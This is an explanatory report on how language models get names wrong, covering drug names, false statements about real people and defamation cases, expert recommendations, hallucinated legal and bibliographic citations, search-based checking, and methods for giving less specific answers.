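A made-up drug name often does no harm, because no pharmacy stocks the drug. A wrong but real name is more dangerous, because the pharmacist may hand over a medicine that does something else. Models make similar mistakes with people's names. The person usually exists, but the model puts them in the wrong field or attributes someone else's criminal record to them. Checking that a name exists won't catch the wrong drug or the false claim about a real person, and these mistakes can injure people or damage their reputations.

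### Brand names, generic names and look-alikes

A drug's generic name identifies its active ingredient, and a brand name identifies one company's product. Zoloft, for example, is a brand of the antidepressant sertraline. The World Health Organization standardises many of the endings of generic names to show a drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins, so drugs in the same class have similar names by design. Some unrelated drugs also have similar names by accident, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

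Drug names also differ between countries. Paracetamol in Britain is acetaminophen in the United States. Brand names can be more confusing, because companies in different countries sometimes use the same one for different drugs. Flomax is a prostate drug in the United States but an anti-inflammatory in Italy.

Models use brand names more often with patients than with professionals. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health recommendations, counts the names that models used for three drugs. Among answers that mentioned sertraline, "Zoloft" appeared in 35.3% of answers to patients and 16.5% of answers to clinicians. For lisdexamfetamine, an ADHD drug, a third of the answers to patients gave only the brand name Vyvanse, but the drug is sold in Britain as Elvanse. Patients may recognise a brand more easily, but the generic name works in more places, so a model that is sure of both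 should give both.

### How models handle drug names

Models don't always treat two names for a drug as equivalent. In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in two sets of medical exam questions, and accuracy fell by 1% to 10%, although the right answers hadn't changed. The researchers suspected that some of the original questions were in the models' training data, so confusion about drugs may not be the only cause of the drop.

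In 2025, Omar and colleagues planted one invented detail, such as a disease or lab test that doesn't exist, in each of 300 patient descriptions. Six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A cautionary prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%.

*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on invented drug names that joined a made-up beginning to a real drug ending, such as "dimicillin". The models accepted these names as real more often than they accepted made-up words without a drug ending, such as "dimiglimto". Two small models with extra medical training did worst, and often accepted the meaningless words too. Step-by-step reasoning generally made models more cautious, though it also made them slightly worse at recognising real drugs.

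Of 70 answers that treated a fake drug as real, 79% contained claims that the researchers could trace to a real drug. A patient who misremembers a drug's name could therefore get accurate information about a different medicine, usually without any expression of doubt.

Models also rely on the endings of real drugs' names. One small model, OLMo-3-7B, described antazoline, an antihistamine, as if it worked like naphazoline, a decongestant. In a multiple-choice test, another, Qwen2.5-7B, identified 206 of 653 real drugs mainly from their endings. OLMo tended to rely more on endings for drugs that seldom appeared in its training text, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.2. The analysis requires access to a model's probabilities, so Mo and colleagues couldn't run it on the leading closed models.

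A drug name's ending is still useful evidence if the model presents it as evidence. If a user with a penicillin allergy asks about "dimicillin", the model should say that the name looks like a penicillin's, that it doesn't recognise the name, and that the user should check the packet before taking anything. The small models rarely gave this kind of explanation. Qwen chose the meaning that the ending implied for 41 of 70 fake drugs, but mentioned the ending in only eight of those explanations.

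Names can mislead even without standardised endings. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) finds that models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese drugs when they identify the ingredients. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, several models had satisfactory overall scores on China's pharmacist licensing exam but made up drug names, doses or side effects in answer to obscure questions.

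### A drug, a class or a property

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. The model could name a drug, such as paracetamol. It could name a class to avoid, the nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which make bleeding more likely. Or it could describe what the user needs, a painkiller that doesn't increase the risk of bleeding, and send them to a pharmacist with a list of everything they take.

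A drug's name is the easiest answer to act on, but the drug may be wrong for this user for reasons the model can't see, such as liver disease. A model is more likely to get the class right, since it has read about the class every time it read about one of its members. But the user then has to know which drugs belong to the class, and many people wouldn't recognise the ibuprofen in their cupboard as an NSAID. The model can describe the property needed even if it can't recall a single suitable drug. A pharmacist can use that description to choose a product after checking the user's other medicines, but it is of little use if the pharmacy is shut.

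A good answer to this question would warn against NSAIDs, give ibuprofen and aspirin as examples, and tell the user to ask a pharmacist how much paracetamol is safe with warfarin, since regular use of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect.

Whenever a model names a drug, it should add what the drug is for, as in "hydroxyzine, the antihistamine", so the user and the pharmacist can notice if the name and the purpose don't match.

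### When the vaguer answer is dangerous

A confidence threshold close to 1 makes sense for naming a drug that the user might take, but not for naming one in a warning. A false warning that two drugs interact may take the user a few minutes to check with a pharmacist, while a missed interaction may put them in hospital. If missing the interaction is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, so the model should name the suspected drug even at low confidence.

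In practice the threshold should be somewhat higher, because people stop reading warnings when they see too many. A false alarm worded as "check with a pharmacist before you take these together" does little harm, but one worded as "stop taking your warfarin" could cause a stroke.

A model should also name the ingredient when a user may have taken an overdose. Someone who has taken Tylenol and a cold remedy may not know that both contain acetaminophen, and they wouldn't learn from "be careful when combining painkillers" that they may have taken a double dose. The model should tell them to contact a poison centre or the emergency services immediately. Too much acetaminophen can destroy the liver, but people may feel fairly well for the first day, so "see a doctor if you feel unwell" could delay treatment until it is much less effective.

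After calling an ambulance for an opioid overdose, a bystander needs to know the name naloxone. It reverses the effects of opioids, comes as a nasal spray in many places, and does little harm to someone who hasn't taken opioids. "An opioid antagonist" describes it accurately, but few bystanders would know what to look for from that description.

Delayed care can be the main harm even when the user didn't ask about a drug. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

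### Facts about a named person

OpenAI's older test for false statements about people was PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. OpenAI's o1 model, announced in December 2024, scored 47% for accuracy and 16% for hallucination, according to figures Anand (2025) collected from the companies' own reports. If both are shares of all the questions, about a quarter of the answers o1 gave were wrong.

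More recent error rates vary widely. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested 20 models and found that the share of their stated facts that contradicted the reference text ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. For example, one model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, but Wikipedia has 1970. Web search seems to help. OpenAI tested five models with browsing turned on, from o3 to GPT-5, and their average error rates were between 0.6% and 5.7% on three sets of long answers, one of them biographies.

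Obscure people are much harder for a model to get right. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. Of the death dates the model gave, 73.1% matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, two public databases. The rate was 89.6% for the people it named as the philosophers' influences. The death dates are the stronger evidence, because each philosopher has only one, whereas a real influence may be missing from both databases.

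In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models to write his biography so he could check every claim from his own knowledge. He is a software researcher who describes himself as not widely known. Of the 33 models, 13 made no errors, while Grok 4 made nine, including crediting him with awards he had never won. Release date was a poor predictor of accuracy, as GPT-4o-mini made no errors and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro made four.

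These are counts of errors, so they favour short answers. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors. The longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and contained at least ten. A model that isn't sure about someone can therefore do better by writing less. GPT-5 also told the reader where to find more accurate information, which Monperrus recommends.

Many of the wrong names in these biographies belonged to real things. Models placed Monperrus at universities where he had never worked, and credited him with GenProg, a program that other researchers wrote. Models often confuse similar names in other kinds of facts too. In *FactNet* (2026), 34% of the wrong answers confused related things with similar names, and 28% gave one date in place of another, such as a death date for a birth date.

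### Recommending an expert

When a user asks for an expert, the model has to find someone who fits. Scholars are the best-studied case. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open models to recommend physicists. Most of the people were real, but accuracy dropped when the request specified a field, a period or a career stage. The models also favoured highly cited researchers. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in a follow-up with the same title, tested 22 models and again found that they were better at naming real people than at matching these details.

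In the third study in the series, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) put 928,800 queries to 43 models, covering six disciplines, and checked the field only for people they could match to a real researcher. The share of these people in the right field was about 30 percentage points lower when a request asked for five names instead of one, and about 42 points lower when it asked for ten. Some of the people counted as outside the field may have been reasonable suggestions, since a physicist who studies teaching could appear in the records under another discipline. But as with lists of papers, a short list of names the model is confident about is better than a padded one.

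Requests for junior professors often produced senior ones. The share of people at the right career stage was about 33 percentage points higher when the request was for a senior professor. This matters to a student looking for a supervisor, because the most famous person in a field may have no time for them. When the prompt placed the user in Ecuador instead of Germany, the share of recommended people who worked in the user's country fell by about 30 percentage points.

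Web search doesn't solve all of this. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested it with two Gemini models and found at most a small increase in the share of recommended people who were real, along with a narrower range of recommendations.

Models still invent experts, and some of these invented people now have a publication record. beSpacific's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) describes research on names that models repeatedly give to invented experts. "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" have appeared as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors in hundreds of AI-generated documents. As with invented papers and cases, finding such a name in a search doesn't prove that the person exists.

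We can't assume that the rates for scholars apply to lawyers and doctors, who also need a current licence in the right place. A model can't confirm a licence from memory, because people retire, move and lose their licences, but many countries have public registers of both professions. Instead of naming a solicitor, a model could tell an English user to look for one who handles boundary disputes, check them on the Solicitors Regulation Authority's register, and ask how many similar cases they have taken on.

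Some models already point to a source when asked about people. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) tested whether models could list researchers' co-authors, and several answers referred the user to Google Scholar or PubMed. One listed names with a request to verify them. Google Scholar is a sensible place to look up a known researcher's co-authors, but someone who needs an expert also has to know what to search for, such as people with recent papers on the exact problem.

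### False accusations and the law

In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as a child abuser who had confessed in court. It also gave his address and phone number. Bernklau had reported on such crimes for years, and the chatbot had apparently attributed crimes he covered to him. Magnussen and Böhme explain in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that a filter then stopped Copilot from using his name. This blocked the false accusation, but it could also hide his journalism from readers and employers.

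James Keene, who went into a prison to befriend a suspected serial killer, alleges a similar mix-up. Apple TV dramatised his story in *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One summary allegedly cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but the complaint says the article contained no such claim. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that false statements continued until at least late September.

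A vaguer answer wouldn't have protected either man, because "He has a criminal past" is just as false as the original accusation and nearly as harmful. Leaving out the name may not help much either, since readers in Tübingen might recognise Bernklau from a description of a local court reporter.

American law makes these cases difficult to win. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Everything-PR's *When AI Generates Your Crisis* (2026) identifies *Walters v. OpenAI*, filed in 2023, as the first reported suit of this kind. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

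In July 2026, Google failed to end a defamation suit brought by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's unusual theory for proving actual malice, in which Google's own chatbot allegedly produced statements incriminating the company. Such statements seem weak evidence on their own, because a chatbot that invents facts about Starbuck could also invent facts about Google.

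Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to have their data corrected or erased, without having to prove malice. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. These rights are harder to apply to a language model than to a database, because a model has no single entry to correct. Magnussen and Böhme regard the current methods for making models "unlearn" information as a starting point at best.

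### How the thresholds compare

The figures below are invented, and only their order matters. Each loss is relative to what the user gains from a correct answer.

| What the model would name | Loss if wrong (gain if right = 1) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that may interact with the user's medicine | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| An expert to contact | 2 | 0.67 |
| A public figure's year of birth | 4 | 0.80 |
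| A drug to take | 999 | 0.999 |
| A person who committed a crime | 9,999 | 0.9999 |

A model that gets 2% of its facts wrong, as GPT-5 Mini did in *Beyond Questions*, can usually give a birth year from memory, but that error rate would be 200 times too high for accusations. A model should therefore accuse a named person of a crime only when it has a reliable source in its context, and should check that the source describes that person as the offender and not as the victim, witness or reporter.

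The threshold for accusing someone is higher than for naming a drug, partly because other people can catch a wrong drug. A pharmacist may question it, and the leaflet lists what it treats. Nobody checks a false accusation before someone reads it, and the person accused may not find out for months. The user also tends to gain less from an accusation than from a treatment.

A model should need less evidence to warn about a drug than about a person, because a false warning about a person harms that person. Someone choosing a childminder has a good reason to ask about criminal convictions, but the model should explain how to request an official background check instead of passing on a suspicion.

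## Looking a name up before giving it

A model with a search tool can find a thing and read about it before naming it, rather than rely on memory. How much this helps depends on what the model checks, because a quick search for a remembered name shows little more than whether something by that name exists.

### The procedure

For the borehole request, a careful lookup has six steps:

1. Write the need as a description, such as "a Python package that reads Log ASCII Standard well logs".
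2. Search with that description.
3. Pick a candidate from the results, such as lasio.
4. Confirm in a registry, here PyPI, that the candidate exists.
5. Open its documentation and confirm that it does what the answer will claim.
6. Name it, with a link to the page that supports the claim.

The search should begin with the need. A model that searches for "laspy" will find laspy and plenty of documentation about LAS files. Searching for well logs gives the model a chance to notice that laspy is the wrong package, and may turn up others, such as welly, that it hadn't thought of. If it finds nothing suitable, it already has a description to give the user.

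The registry and the documentation catch different failures:

| Problem with the name | Example | Registry check | Reading the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has that name | An invented package | Catches it, unless someone has since registered the name | Finds nothing to read |
| The thing is real but unsuitable | laspy | Misses it | Catches it, because the documentation describes lidar |
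| A detail is wrong | lasio with full support for version 3 | Misses it | Catches it if the model looks for that detail |
| The thing is out of date | pylas | Misses it, because PyPI still lists the package | Catches it if the model reaches the project's current page |

Checking that a name exists doesn't catch names that are real but wrong. Suppose that, of 100 names a model remembers, 80 are right, 5 are invented and 15 are real but wrong. A perfect registry check removes the 5 invented names, leaving 95, of which 84% are right. To reach the 99% that the court filing needs, the model would also have to catch about 95% of the wrong real names by reading.

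When a model looks up a name, it should check that the page states the specific claim it needs. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests models as judges of whether a web page supports a sentence that cites it. The judges are told to assess whether the page is relevant and, separately, whether the particular facts, numbers and dates appear there. On relevance, they disagreed most often about pages that were on the right topic but had the facts wrong. For example, laspy's page would pass a check for whether it is about LAS files, but it doesn't say that the package reads well logs.

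### Legal research tools

Legal publishers adopted retrieval early. By 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling assistants that fetched documents from the companies' own databases before answering, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these products and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without retrieval. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad.

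Eighty of the queries were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

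| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But Ask Practical Law AI made fewer errors partly because it left most questions without a full answer, and it gave almost as many false or misleading answers as accurate ones. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake.

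Many of the errors involved real cases. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a case known as *Arturo D.* as good law while citing the decision that overruled it. Both citations would pass a check that the case exists. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that didn't support the stated principle.

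These tests took place in spring 2024, and LLRX (2026) notes that they didn't cover the companies' newer assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports a later test of ChatGPT and three smaller legal products on about 200 US legal questions from law firms. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, and the legal products scored between 78% and 81%. The legal products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on citing relevant and valid sources. All four had higher overall scores than a group of lawyers working without AI.

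The results may make legal products in general look better than they are, because vendors could withdraw before publication. The vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part in this one.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems on 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code in French. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four models. GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, but 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers contained at least one claim that the reference answer didn't support. The worst system's rate on the GDPR was 48%.

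The search method made a large difference, but neither method was always better. Replacing keyword search with a search by meaning raised GPT-5's rate on the GDPR from 20% to 36%, but lowered GPT-4's from 31% to 20%. The exact figures need some caution because a second count, limited to answers that contradicted the reference, should have given a lower rate than the first. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, it gave 17%, compared with 8% in the first count.

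Newer commercial assistants haven't ended the problem in court either. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court became suspicious of a brief with the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results" and found three problematic citations in it, according to the opinion as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The lawyer admitted that a staff member had produced the first draft with CoCounsel, and said he then spent six hours working on it (*United States v. Farris*). His editing didn't remove the mistakes, though he may have introduced some of them himself, and one case can't establish an error rate.

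### References written with web search

A bibliography entry should be an easier test than a legal question, because you can check every detail against the publisher's record. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models web search and asked them for BibTeX entries for 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. BibTeX is a file format that stores each detail of a reference, such as the author, title or year, in its own field. The prompt gave the paper's title and one or two of its authors, so the model only had to find the rest.

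Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. These are the results for the individual fields:

| Result | Share of fields |
|---|---|
| Correct | 83.6% |
| Missing | 10.1% |
| Partly correct | 3.5% |
| Invented | 1.8% |
| Copied from another paper or the wrong version | 1.0% |

The true share of correct entries is probably lower, because the author field was counted as correct if the first author's surname was right. When every surname had to match, the accuracy of that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

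Even with search, the models still did better on famous papers. They got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched for more than 97% of the recent ones. On recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of fields right, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got little more than half. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them. They couldn't confirm this because the companies don't reveal where each detail came from.

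Their fix is a small program, clibib, that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases without using a model. In one of the two setups they tried, GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while they searched and wrote. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields they had previously got right.

Separating the two jobs worked better. The model first wrote its entry, then clibib fetched the record and checked that the titles were similar, and then the model corrected its entry against the record. Across all three models, 91.5% of fields and 78.3% of whole entries were then correct, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the previously correct fields.

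Part of that advantage may come from a better query. In the published procedure, the separate lookup starts from the paper's web address or DOI in the benchmark's data, which a user asking for a reference would rarely supply. The researchers also built their answer key partly from the same databases that clibib uses, but the gain was slightly larger in the fields where they had checked the key against other sources.

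A record can't help much when the model has the wrong paper. In 14 entries, at least three fields came from a different work, and the fix fully corrected only two of them. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend checking the author, year and journal to detect this error, because these fields tend to be wrong together. An agent should confirm which paper it has found before it copies the volume and page numbers.

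### Links that don't support the claim

Assistants that search the web usually link to their sources, and deep-research agents, which run many searches to write a long report, can include more than a hundred links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten such systems and found that between 5% and 18% didn't work, depending on the system.

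To find out why, the researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they counted the link as invented. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all the links had never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of these may have been real pages. The two deep-research agents invented more of their links on average than the simpler search assistants, 10.7% against 4.8%. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once worked.

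Dead links are fairly easy to fix if the model checks its links and acts on the results. When GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could use a link checker and revise their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, used the same checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links, and used another model to compare each linked page with the text that cited it. These are five of the results:

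| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic would think much better of these reports than they deserve.

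The last column may be too harsh. If a passage had a link only at the end, Onweller and colleagues treated that link as the source for all the unlinked sentences before it, including any that were the model's own commentary. The judge also failed claims when it was uncertain. But the same rules applied to every model, and the best of these five did almost twice as well as the worst.

More searching made the problem worse. When GPT-5.4 could make at most two searches or other tool calls, the linked pages supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suggest that models mix up their sources when they have too many. When someone wants one package or one case, a model should probably read a few promising pages properly and stop when it has found what it needs.

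How often a chatbot gives links is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave links in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. But the test covered only six chatbots, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### How a lookup can mislead

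Registries and databases can contain invented names. A package name that models tend to invent will pass a registry check if someone has registered it, as happened with 25 of the names in Churilov's test. Reading the package's documentation may not help, because an attacker can write it to describe exactly what the user wants. A recommendation from an established project is better evidence. For example, the lasio documentation recommends welly. If lasio is trustworthy, that is a reason to trust welly that doesn't depend on welly's own description.

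Judge Castel attached a copy of *Varghese*, a fake case from *Mata v. Avianca*, to his decision. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within a few days, the publishers replaced the text with an image. Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real case that has the same citation, so a working link in a legal database doesn't prove that the named case exists.

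By June 2026, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions that discuss such citations, and Westlaw on 797. But a model may never see the warning, because a retrieval tool may pass it only a few paragraphs from the middle of a decision. A model that finds a case mentioned in another decision should therefore open the case itself.

An incomplete index causes the opposite mistake by making real names look invented. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and looked up every statute they cited in an index built from court decisions. With an early version of the index, between 15% and 21% of the citations seemed invented. With a much larger version ten weeks later, the figure for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%. All 54 citations that the early index had flagged were real.

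The larger index flagged four citations. Two gave article numbers beyond the end of the code, and one was a real article that no court in the index had cited. Ovcharov, who works for a legal AI company, couldn't tell whether the fourth was invented or had been repealed. The low rate doesn't mean the models cited the right law.

New things are the most likely to be missing from an index. In the BibTeX study, clibib found no record in 14.7% of its lookups for recent papers, compared with 9.2% for rarely cited older ones. An old index can also contain outdated entries, such as a withdrawn package or a page that has moved.

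Models now write some of the pages in search results, and those pages can repeat the same mistakes. Churilov found that different models can invent the same package name, so two articles that recommend it are not necessarily independent. A search engine may rank both above the real package's own page. The model should follow such articles back to a page maintained by the people responsible for the thing, such as a project's code repository, a publisher's page for a paper or a court's own copy of a decision. If none leads to such a page, the model should treat the name as unconfirmed, however many times it appears.

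### When the lookup fails

If the model can't confirm a name, it should give the description it wrote at the start instead. A failed search is stronger evidence against a name when the registry is more complete. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a name and the registry doesn't have it. If the registry lists every real item, the name is wrong. If it lists only 89% of them, roughly the share of lookups that succeeded for clibib, there is still about a 31% chance that the name is real, which is too low for the library suggestion and far too low for the court filing.

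When a search doesn't find a name, the model should not replace it with a similar one from memory. The replacement is usually a name the model rated less likely than the first, and the user may assume it came from the search. In Vals AI's test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law and then answered from memory. The graders gave some of these answers partial credit. That may be fair for a general explanation of the law, but a case name recalled from memory would need to be checked separately.

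A search tool can make the same kind of substitution. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because one of the parties was named Luther. If a search finds only a similar name, the model should treat the search as failed or ask the user whether they meant that name.

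The model may also have to withdraw the claim that depended on the name. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case but left out the citation that would have let a lawyer discover the error. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the text first and then suppressed citations to overruled decisions.

A search that finds nothing is different from one that doesn't finish. The link checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links in the revised answers, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to real pages. A user who reads "I couldn't open the publisher's site" knows to try it themselves, but has no reason to keep looking after reading "PyPI has no package with that name."

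If the search fails, a good answer to the borehole user would be "I couldn't confirm a package for this", followed by the earlier advice to search PyPI for well logs and skip the lidar packages. If the user supplied the name, the model should say it couldn't find that name, since the user may have misspelled it.

### When a lookup isn't worth the delay

A lookup is worthwhile only if it takes less time than the average loss it prevents. If a model is 99.9% sure of the name NumPy and a wrong package would waste 40 minutes, the average loss is 2.4 seconds, so a half-minute search isn't worthwhile. For the lawyer, who would lose 990 minutes, the average loss at the same confidence is about 59 seconds, so the search is still worthwhile.

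It is harder to know whether the 99.9% is right. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 of the papers in the BibTeX study, and 48 of them were highly cited. It got 85.1% of their fields right, compared with 91.7% for all highly cited papers. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can be too confident about the details of famous papers. The search is still needed for a bibliography, though someone who only wants to find such a paper could do without it.

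A model can also skip the lookup when the user has supplied a reliable document that contains the name, or wants a rough list of ideas to check themselves. When a bystander at an overdose asks for help, the model should name naloxone without searching first.

In less urgent cases, a model can reduce the user's wait by giving the description straight away and adding the name when the search finishes. It can also look up ten references at the same time, which takes about as long as the slowest lookup.

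## Writing a description the user can act on

If a model can't confirm a name, it has to write a description instead, and a careless description is hardly better than "I don't know". Researchers have developed several methods for making doubtful statements less specific, and have tested them mainly on facts such as dates and birthplaces, where a less specific answer still answers part of the question. These methods are good at removing doubtful details, but someone trying to find a package or a paper also needs something to search with.

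### Selective Abstraction

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, by Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, describes a method called Selective Abstraction. The model writes an answer as usual and then edits it:

1. It splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each give one fact about one thing.
2. It gives every claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim that scores below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe". Each version has to be true if the one before it is true. The model scores these as well.
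4. It keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
5. It writes a new text from the versions it kept, without adding anything.

Suppose a model writes this sentence, in which two details are wrong:

"Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting", a 2004 paper by Goldsmith and colleagues, reports five experiments on how precisely people answer from memory.

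With a threshold of 80 and some invented scores, the editing could go like this:

| Claim about the paper | Score | Version kept | Score of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is by Goldsmith and colleagues | 92 | The same | 92 |
| It appeared in 2004 | 55 | It appeared in the early 2000s | 88 |
| It reports five experiments | 40 | It reports several experiments | 85 |
| It is about how precisely people answer from memory | 96 | The same | 96 |

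The model then writes:

"Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting", a paper by Goldsmith and colleagues from the early 2000s, reports several experiments on how precisely people answer from memory.

The paper actually appeared in 2002 and reports three experiments, so the edited sentence is correct. A reader can still use it to find the paper.

Goren and colleagues measure the results by risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims in the text that lack support, according to an automated fact-checker that searches Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains. To put a number on the information in a claim, they count how many things of the same kind the claim fits:

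information = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that kind)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while a claim that fits everybody scores 0.

Raising the threshold tends to lower both risk and coverage. To compare methods across the whole range, the researchers plot risk against coverage and measure the area under the curve (smaller is better). They tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions about other subjects. Compared with deleting every claim below the threshold, Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 20.68% for the biographies and 13.24% for the other subjects. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

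Most of this gain seems to come from rewording claims instead of deleting them, and less from the careful series of versions. When the researchers simply told the models to revise each doubtful claim, Selective Abstraction's area was only 7% to 8% smaller on average, and for one model on biographies it was slightly larger.

The confidence scores aren't reliable probabilities. When gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor, a threshold of 98 removed 82% of the information, but one in six of the remaining claims still lacked support. So a developer has to choose the threshold by testing it on answers that someone has already checked. Goren and colleagues give a procedure for this, which on average brought the risk close to the target.

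The editing also raised the average time for a gpt-oss-120b biography from 109 to 281 seconds. Each biography has about 70 claims, so editing one sentence would take much less time. But if only one name is in doubt, a half-minute lookup is probably a better use of the time.

### Answer sets and guarantees

Selective Abstraction builds on *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, in which Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argued that tests should accept correct answers at several levels of precision and give more credit for the finer ones. They built a set of 12,452 questions with answers of this kind. They also had models answer each question several times and then give the most specific answer consistent with all the attempts, such as the year 1879 in the example of Einstein's birth. When the scoring accepted coarser answers, this method's accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

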